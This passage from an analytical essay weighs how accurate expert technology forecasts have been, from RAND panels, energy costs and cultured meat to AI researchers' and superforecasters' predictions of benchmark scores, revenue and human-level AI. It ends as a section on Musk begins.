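Both Fye and Mullins found that forecasts put events too late about as often as too early. This doesn't rule out a bias toward optimism, because one can measure an error in years only if the event has happened. In Mullins's data that was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts, so the comparison leaves out the other 187. Some of those were forecasts that things would stay as they were, and her team didn't look for a date when such a forecast failed. Many of the rest were presumably about things that still hadn't arrived, which is the most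 optimistic kind of error.

Only 19 of the RAND panel's 58 expert forecasts described events that had happened by the time Mullins's team checked. On average, those 19 events happened six years earlier than predicted. Pushing every date back would therefore have made the successful forecasts worse without fixing the failed ones. Someone correcting the panel's forecasts would have needed to lower the probability that each event would happen at all.

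Mullins also found that accuracy did not decline as forecasts extended further into the future. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. This conflicts with the sharp drop in the earlier technology data, but the 30% rule probably explains some of the difference, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one. Also, almost a third of her forecasts were about population, which changes slowly. These figures therefore can't show that a five-year technology forecast is as reliable as a one-year forecast.

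### Military technology and the definition of success

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. The statements came from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a Brookings scholar, the output of an Army project, and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them graded each statement.

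Kott and Perconti give three figures for accuracy:

- The average grade was 0.76.
- If one counts every statement that was at least half true, 81% were correct.
- If one counts statements that pointed to a promising and still active line of research, 89% were correct. A weapon that nobody has managed to build can pass this test.

Even the lowest figure is far above the 14% for long horizons in the Tauri data. Kott and Perconti, however, asked only whether a system existed anywhere in the world by the deadline. A system qualified if someone had tested and qualified it, offered it for sale, or put it into experimental use. They counted a predicted drone that arrived 12 years early as a success, though it would have failed under the 30% rule.

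Their definition is closer to what most listeners want to know, since someone who hears "within two years" doesn't mind if the technology arrives in one. But it measures whether a technology exists, not how widely it is used, so it gives little support to an expert's prediction that half of all hospitals will be using a new scanner.

Kott and Perconti made some choices that led to harsher grading. For example, they dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "may be available if the research succeeds" became "will be available". Other choices made the grading more lenient. They left out statements too vague to assess, and the judges worked for the US Army, as did some of the forecasters. The list also includes contradictory statements. One source said there would be no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others said an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy another aircraft,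 so at least one of these statements was almost certain to earn some credit. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge a larger omission, that they didn't count important technologies that no one on their list had predicted.

The difference between fields is more useful than the overall score because the same judges applied the same rules to both groups. The 38 statements about sensing, communications, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's panel had found a similar gap, and Fye and colleagues had found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. This pattern is good evidence that information technology has been easier to forecast than machinery, at least in forecasts of what will exist.

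### Energy costs and cultured meat

Two fields with good records show why no single correction, such as doubling whatever time the expert gives, works for every field.

Jing Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, compared cost forecasts made in earlier years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give a range of values and their probabilities. Others came from simple statistical models that the researchers ran on the data available at the time.

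The simplest model says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another, called Wright's law, ties the fall to how much the industry has produced:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here *a* sets the starting cost, and *b* determines how fast the cost falls as the industry learns. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, this factor is about 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

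The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer to it. But for almost all the technologies, costs fell faster than either the experts or the models had predicted. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments supported new technologies and markets grew.

Experts can understand a technology well and still get its future cost wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel knows each doubling of production cuts costs by 20% and expects production to double in ten years. If the cost starts at 100, the panel forecasts 80. But if subsidies make production grow eightfold, that is three doublings, and the cost falls to 100 × 0.8³, or about 51. The panel's forecast is too high because it underestimated how much people would buy, even though it knew how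 production affects cost.

Forecasts about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, have by contrast mostly been too optimistic. Neil Dullaghan, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, collected 273 public predictions about it in 2021, mostly from companies in the business. Of the 84 that had come due, nine (11%) were right. Hampton Creek, a food company later renamed Eat Just, said in 2017 that it would be selling cultured meat by the end of 2018. It made its first sale in December 2020, at a restaurant in Singapore, after about 42 months instead of 18, a slippage factor of 2.3. Even then the company sold only tiny amounts, for less than they cost to make, and forecasts of cheap cultured meat in supermarkets have done worse. Self-driving cars have fallen behind forecasts in a similar way.

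Doubling the time the expert predicted would have improved Hampton Creek's forecast by moving it to the middle of 2020, but it would have made forecasts of energy costs less accurate. If a panel predicts that a cost will halve in ten years and it halves in five, the panel is off by five years. A listener who doubles the panel's estimate to 20 years is off by 15.

The energy and cultured-meat records differ in more than the field, so they don't show that energy experts are pessimists and food companies are optimists. The energy experts were answering researchers' questions, and most had little to gain from forecasting a low price, while the cultured-meat companies were raising money. The energy forecasts also concerned the price of things that factories were already making, whereas a cultured-meat company has to solve the biology, build the plant and satisfy the regulator before it can sell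 anything, and a delay in any of these delays the sale. Solar start-ups' announcements about their own next products might also have given dates that were too early.

How much to correct a forecast depends on who made it and what it predicts. A company's prediction of when it will launch its first product needs the largest correction. When independent experts forecast a quantity with a long measured trend, there is no general reason to assume a later date than they predict, and the trend may show that they are too cautious.

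### Why past forecasts are hard to score

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Mullins's study, Muehlhauser concluded that he had learnt little of value from the record of long-range forecasting, including most of the studies above. Several of his complaints apply equally to forecasts a few years ahead.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast must be right to be reliable. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to grade, and it was wrong, since the figure was about 370. A panel asked to grade a vague forecast has to decide what the forecaster meant, and judges who know how things turned out may choose the reading that came true.

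Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. In 1980 forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's researchers could find population figures only for nearby years. Her team could determine the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered assessable, and 152 of those succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if every unchecked forecast failed, to 63%, if every one succeeded. The true rate is surely nearer the middle, but nobody can show that the forecasts the team could check were typical of the rest.

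Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A listener can use their success rate as a prior, but can't use it to work out how much more likely an event is when the next expert says 80% instead of 60%.

Most studies have no benchmark either. Anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Without a trend line or a poll of educated outsiders on the same questions, 76% for one list and 45% for another may only mean that the first list was easier. Tetlock's study of political experts is better because it used random guessing as a benchmark. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

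The forecasts that get scored are also a selective sample. Open Philanthropy points out that writers who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few old predictions that look prescient, and sceptics cite a few that failed badly. Systematic collections reduce this problem but can't remove it. People who think a technology is impossible don't usually publish a date for it, so dated predictions come mostly from people who expected success. The cultured-meat data may therefore make the whole field look more optimistic than it was. This matters less to our listener, because he is also hearing from somebody who chose to give a date.

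Finally, the forecasters often had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or paid for even the most famous long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked how accurate they were. A leader whose forecast will still be on video in two years has more to lose from being wrong, so she may take more care than a committee did in 1964. But she also has incentives to exaggerate that those committees mostly lacked.

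### Base rates for forecasts of one to five years

The figure of about 38% for horizons of one to five years is the best general starting point, but it counts events that fell inside the 30% window, while the listener wants to know how often the event had happened by the predicted date. Suppose 38 of 100 forecast events fall inside the window, spread evenly around the predicted date, so that 19 happened by then. If none of the other 62 ever happened, the total stays at 19. If all 62 happened, half of them early, the total is 19 + 31 = 50. The rate is therefore between 19% and 50%, and a third is a reasonable guess.

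The table lists this figure with the others. It includes the clinical-trial record because trials usually last a few years and the forecasters were predicting their own work.

| What the forecast is about | Record | How far to trust it at one to five years |
|---|---|---|
| A technology event by a stated date (Fye and colleagues) | 38% near the date; perhaps a third by the date | Moderately. The horizon is right, but the second figure is an estimate and the forecasts come from many kinds of source |
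| A company's own new type of product (cultured meat) | 11% of predictions that had come due | Well for start-ups that still need a factory and a regulator's approval. It is one industry, and many of the predictions shared the same obstacles |
| The finishing date of the expert's own project (clinical trials) | 13% on time; 27% in comparable trials | Well for projects with a fixed plan. Strict scoring makes the rate somewhat low |
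| The cost of an energy technology already in production (Meng and colleagues) | Costs mostly fell faster than experts expected | As a guide to direction only. It gives no success rate |
| Whether a military system will exist in 20–30 years (Kott and Perconti) | 76%; 87% for information systems, 65% for physical ones | Poorly as a rate, because decades leave far more time for success. The gap between fields is a reason to go somewhat higher for information technology |
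| Innovations over 33 years (Albright) | 45% | Poorly as a rate. It is a useful warning about lists whose authors call everything "very likely" |
| Experts' dates ten or more years ahead (Mullins) | 16%, against 48% for numerical trends | Hardly at all as a rate, since nearly all of it is one panel. It supports checking an expert's date against a trend |

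## How AI researchers and forecasters have predicted AI progress

The cultured-meat companies and the clinical-trial investigators expected too much too soon. Since about 2021, groups of AI researchers and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, at least in what AI systems can do. Pushing every AI forecast later because other technologies ran late would have made many of these forecasts less accurate.

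### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts and lay people gave much the same dates, and recent predictions looked like old ones that had already failed. They couldn't measure how far off the remaining predictions were, because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

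Those predictions came from people who chose to make them publicly, whereas the research project AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Another is when machines could take over every occupation.

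AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the years by which the typical respondent saw a 50% chance of each outcome. The dates for machine intelligence come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The dates for occupations come from the same report, the writer Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human authors.

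| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Years away | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last two columns of dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, yet in 2024 the answers were 56 years apart. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap, but Grace described the two questions in 2016 as different ways of asking the same thing. Many respondents probably came up with a date on the spot.

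The form of the question also affects forecasts of nearer events. In 2016, respondents were asked for the date by which AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty hit, and the typical answer was ten years away. When the question was how likely AI was to be able to do so within ten years, the typical answer was 27.5%. It therefore helps to ask an expert who gives a date how likely the event is by that date. A large mismatch suggests that the expert hasn't thought much about either answer.

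Researchers' forecast date for machine intelligence has moved earlier three times in a row. Someone who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that researchers adjust too slowly. But three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and the first moved the date by only two years.

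The AI Impacts survey is a weak guide to what staff at the leading AI companies believe. About 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff at these companies are probably under-represented because the companies now publish less at the venues it samples.

Experienced forecasters' predictions haven't been steadier. Alexander followed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a fairly modest form of general AI would arrive. The estimate started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and dropped steeply in spring 2022 after two papers that mostly confirmed existing trends.

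### Milestones a few years away

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers when AI would be able to do concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) graded the first survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks after six and a half years. The researchers had the overall pace about right. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.19, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if they had allowed each task half as long again or cut its time by the same factor.

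It is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. A harder comparison is someone who knows the general pace but nothing about the tasks, and so gives each of them a 30% chance. With ten of the 32 done, that person's Brier score is

(10 × 0.7² + 22 × 0.3²) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.215

The researchers did only slightly better than this, although Levermore often rounded their probabilities down, which probably hurt their score. AI had progressed faster than they predicted in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

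Alexander was similarly impressed by the 2016 answers at first. By his count, the researchers put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. Then he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions in the same words.

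Nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 group predicted, and none had come later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, yet the typical respondent in 2022 expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. That may not show ignorance, since people don't expect a survey to ask them to predict something that has already happened. The five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey are a fairer test, and the researchers had predicted that these were between four and ten years away.

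Alexander suspects that people without a worked-out view give whatever delay sounds sensible. They might say six years for anything that seems hard but not impossible, whatever year they are asked. He checked this by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If researchers had kept to fixed dates, the dates wouldn't have moved between surveys, and if they had kept to fixed delays, the dates would have moved by six years. The median shift was three years. So the 2016 group may have done well partly because the delay they habitually give happened to be about right for the next few years.

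When a researcher says "within two years", a listener can ask what she said about the same milestone two years ago. If she also said two years then, her answer may reflect how hard the problem feels to her rather than when anyone will solve it.

### AI experts against superforecasters

The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show whether researchers knew more than other people who had followed the subject. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from forecasters on the platform Hypermind, most of whom were not AI specialists. They predicted scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems.

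The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected scores to reach 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

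The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, including superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments.

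Outcomes are known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the groups gave to four AI results that later occurred. One of the benchmarks involved, QuALITY, tests the reading of long texts.

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
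|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts were surprised too. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030. But all four of their forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters'.

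Across all 38 questions, the experts had no lead over the superforecasters. When the experts forecast within their own subject, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that simply continued the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

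The climate questions are a reason for caution about crediting the AI experts with superior knowledge. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

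The AI experts may therefore simply have been more enthusiastic, in a field where enthusiastic forecasts happened to do better. One test of their knowledge is whether they can predict which tasks AI will master first, since expecting everything early doesn't help with that. In 2016 they did slightly better than a flat guess. In 2022, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks researchers expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did. AI researchers in general seem to have had little of this foresight, and the surveys don't show whether the people running the experiments at the leading companies have more.

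### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave everyone a reason to revise their forecasts. The group that then forecast benchmark results most accurately was both interested in forecasting and close to the field. It was made up of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, around the start of 2025. Almost three-quarters of them had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

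| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

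This is a good record for a year in which some scores more than doubled, though the FrontierMath result makes the group look slightly more accurate than it was. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after it were too high, so the combined median was almost equal to the result.

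The forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench. Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasons and found that some had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to regularly survey a broader group of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd is on the panel and scored his own answers along with the rest. The coding forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research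 Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
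| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on economic growth or employment | Most of the panel: none by now | None seen |

The two accounts give different scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, while Todd gives 53% for the end of that year. The problems change over time and may get harder, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless, so a higher score elsewhere would be compatible with its figure. A reader's comment under the institute's post adds that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.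 Solving eight would give 53%, so the two scores may differ by only three problems. On either figure, the median expert's forecast for 2030 came true about five years early.

Todd thinks his forecasts were too low partly because he misread the shape of the trend. If a score has risen from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who adds two points a year expects 10% three years later, while someone who doubles the score each year expects 32%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new.

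The table overstates how consistently the panel was too cautious. Most of these forecasts are for the end of 2026 or later, and a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as progress passes it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Of the numerical forecasts, only the one for the share of work tasks had reached its date when he wrote, and its error was much smaller.

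The panellists seem to have concluded that they were too cautious. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

People who predict benchmark scores well don't necessarily predict other things about AI well. The AI Digest respondents, who did well on most benchmarks, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave $4.7 billion as the starting point because it used a months-old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the real figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times from there, while many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4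 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The same group overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI compares this to technologists' common mistake of overrating the importance of their technology, although many of the forecasters may just have picked a round number.

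Revenue can grow quickly because customers can start paying for a model on the day it comes out. Effects on employment take longer because firms have to reorganise work first, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how firms behave. In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania argued in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement had clearly been right, which made the absence of visible growth and job losses more puzzling. LEAP's members had mostly expected this. Their forecasts were too low for capabilities and revenue, slightly too low for use at work, and right so far about the wider economy.

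LEAP has also asked about hiring. The median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain at about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. No result is due yet, so the forecast is not yet evidence about the panel's skill. It shows that the experts were considering employment when they forecast few effects.

Suppose a researcher says that AI will pass a certain test in 18 months and that offices will then need half as many staff. A listener has evidence that researchers like her tend to be cautious about the first kind of claim, but he has no comparable reason to raise his estimate of the second.

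### How sure the forecasters were

An expert can pick a good central date and still be too sure of it. The AI Digest survey invited people to add ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the answer, and about a third did. If these people were well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should contain the result.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
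| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

These figures look reasonable for most benchmarks and poor for revenue. They are a rough guide because all the forecasts on a question were compared with the same result. If revenue had grown more slowly, almost all the ranges might have contained it, even if no one had judged the uncertainty better. The ranges in the 2022 AI Impacts survey were far worse, missing eight of nine early milestones.

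Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, also found overconfidence when he asked visitors to his website to give probabilities for questions about AI. In one quiz, from 2023, people estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve a task and then saw whether it had. The visitors chose to take the quiz and may know less than the researchers in the surveys, but Carlini concludes that anyone forecasting AI, including experts, should allow for a very wide range of outcomes.

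Widening a forecast's range is different from moving the forecast later. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2030. A listener who thinks she is overconfident might widen that 80% range to 2027–2034. He would then put the combined chance of it arriving before 2028 or after 2030 at more than her 20%. If a decision depends on whether the milestone arrives in 2027, her overconfidence is a reason for him to give that year a higher probability than she does.

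### One surprise or many

Most of the large errors were in forecasts about language, mathematics and code, and most occurred because language models improved much faster with more computing power and better training than people expected. A model that reads better tends to do better on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY at once, and ChatGPT alone met five of the 2022 milestones. Counting every missed forecast as separate evidence would therefore greatly exaggerate how much is known about forecasters' errors.

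A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable one view made an outcome than another view did. If outcomes are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. The four ratios in the tournament table multiply to about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters. But if all four results reflect one surprise, the combined ratio is only about as large as one typical ratio, or roughly 3. If the Olympiad gold counts as a second surprise, because it came later and depended on newer methods, the combined ratio is about 10. The experts' advantage is probably real, but it is much less certain than four wins out of four suggests.

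The same problem affects the direction of the errors. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that a run will continue as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where k is the number of times something has happened in n trials. If 20 independent forecasts had all underestimated the pace of progress, the chance that the next would do so too would be 21/22, or about 95%. With only two independent forecasts, it would be 3/4. Even 3/4 is too high, because nobody would be asking the question if the errors had been small.

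More than one unexpected development seems to have made forecasts too low. Steinhardt's forecasters, the tournament and the 2022 survey all missed the rise of large language models. LEAP's members knew about that rise when they answered in 2025, but their forecasts were also too low. The most likely new cause is the faster progress since 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. A third such development may be under way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount they found "very unexpected", and they moved their dates earlier. They based this on a recent estimate by METR and warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors.

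Repeated errors don't prove a persistent bias, because forecasters who had corrected fully for the first surprise might still have been surprised by the second. But Todd's halfway forecasts suggest that people who see progress accelerate expect it to return partway to its earlier pace, and that habit would produce the same error each time.

Other evidence suggests that forecasters have expected AI progress too soon. Among the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected, those whose dates had already passed had been too early. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The 2016 researchers thought AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't when Alexander wrote in 2023. Even in 2025, when most errors were underestimates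 of progress, the AI Digest group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

If a typical researcher or generalist forecaster predicts when AI will pass a test in language, mathematics or coding, the record supports assuming a somewhat earlier date, though less confidently than the number of past errors might suggest. It doesn't support the same adjustment for forecasts about robots, or for forecasts by the heads of laboratories, who were often more optimistic than any of these groups.

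### From next year's scores to distant milestones

The tournament's organisers looked for a relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved near-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero. The most and least accurate forecasters disagreed among themselves about as much as everyone else. These results therefore don't show that people who predict next year's benchmarks well can also be trusted about 2035.

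The AI Digest survey found a similar result for AI alone. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, who did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. If one thinks a system that passes these tests will soon do a researcher's job, and the other thinks the tests leave out most of what makes the job hard, they can't settle their disagreement by checking next year's scores.

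The two findings show only that short-range scores haven't yet helped anyone choose between long-range views. They don't show that people who forecast well at short range forecast badly at long range. Testing that directly would require short-range and long-range forecasts from the same people, both with known outcomes, and very few of these exist for AI.

Mathematics offers a partial test of these forecasts. The researchers whose 2016 forecasts scored well over six years also predicted that AI would prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 2066. The 2022 group predicted 2037. In December 2024 the typical respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open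 problems. Mathematicians have not yet formally confirmed the Millennium Prize solution, and doing so could take years. But unless most of these results turn out to be false, researchers who predicted the pace of AI well over six years were wrong by decades about one of its hardest goals.

More evidence will arrive in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions is due to be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

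## How the forecasts of prominent AI figures have turned out

Surveys pool the views of hundreds of researchers, but people usually hear from one famous person at a time. Grading that person's forecasts fairly requires going back to the original words. A forecast is correct if the event happened by the last day its wording allows. If the event came late, the slippage factor (time taken divided by time predicted) measures how late. If it still hasn't happened, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for that factor. The grades below are as of late November 2026.

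### Simon and Minsky

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. Both took about four times as long as Simon had said. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still can't.

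Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, did worse if *Life* magazine quoted him correctly, which he later disputed. In 1970 the magazine reported that he expected a machine to have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The earliest defensible date for such a machine is 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the slippage factor is at least 6.5. Neither man had a measured trend to extend, so their errors are weak evidence about people who now forecast from years of test scores.

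### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but people who repeat the forecast usually leave that out.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks Hinton's as missed because the profession kept growing. The United States had 30,723 radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which supplied those figures, expects the number to rise another 25.7% by 2055 but the shortage of radiologists to continue. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse.

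The headcount is a good test of Hinton's advice but a poor one of his forecast, which was about what deep learning would be able to do. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read scans better, because they also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility. But Hinton was also wrong about what the software would be able to do. By 2021 programs had matched or beaten radiologists in studies of single tasks, such as reading mammograms, but none could read the full range of scans. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His expertise was in neural networks, while the forecast also depended on what radiologists' work involves.

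### Musk on driverless cars and superintelligence

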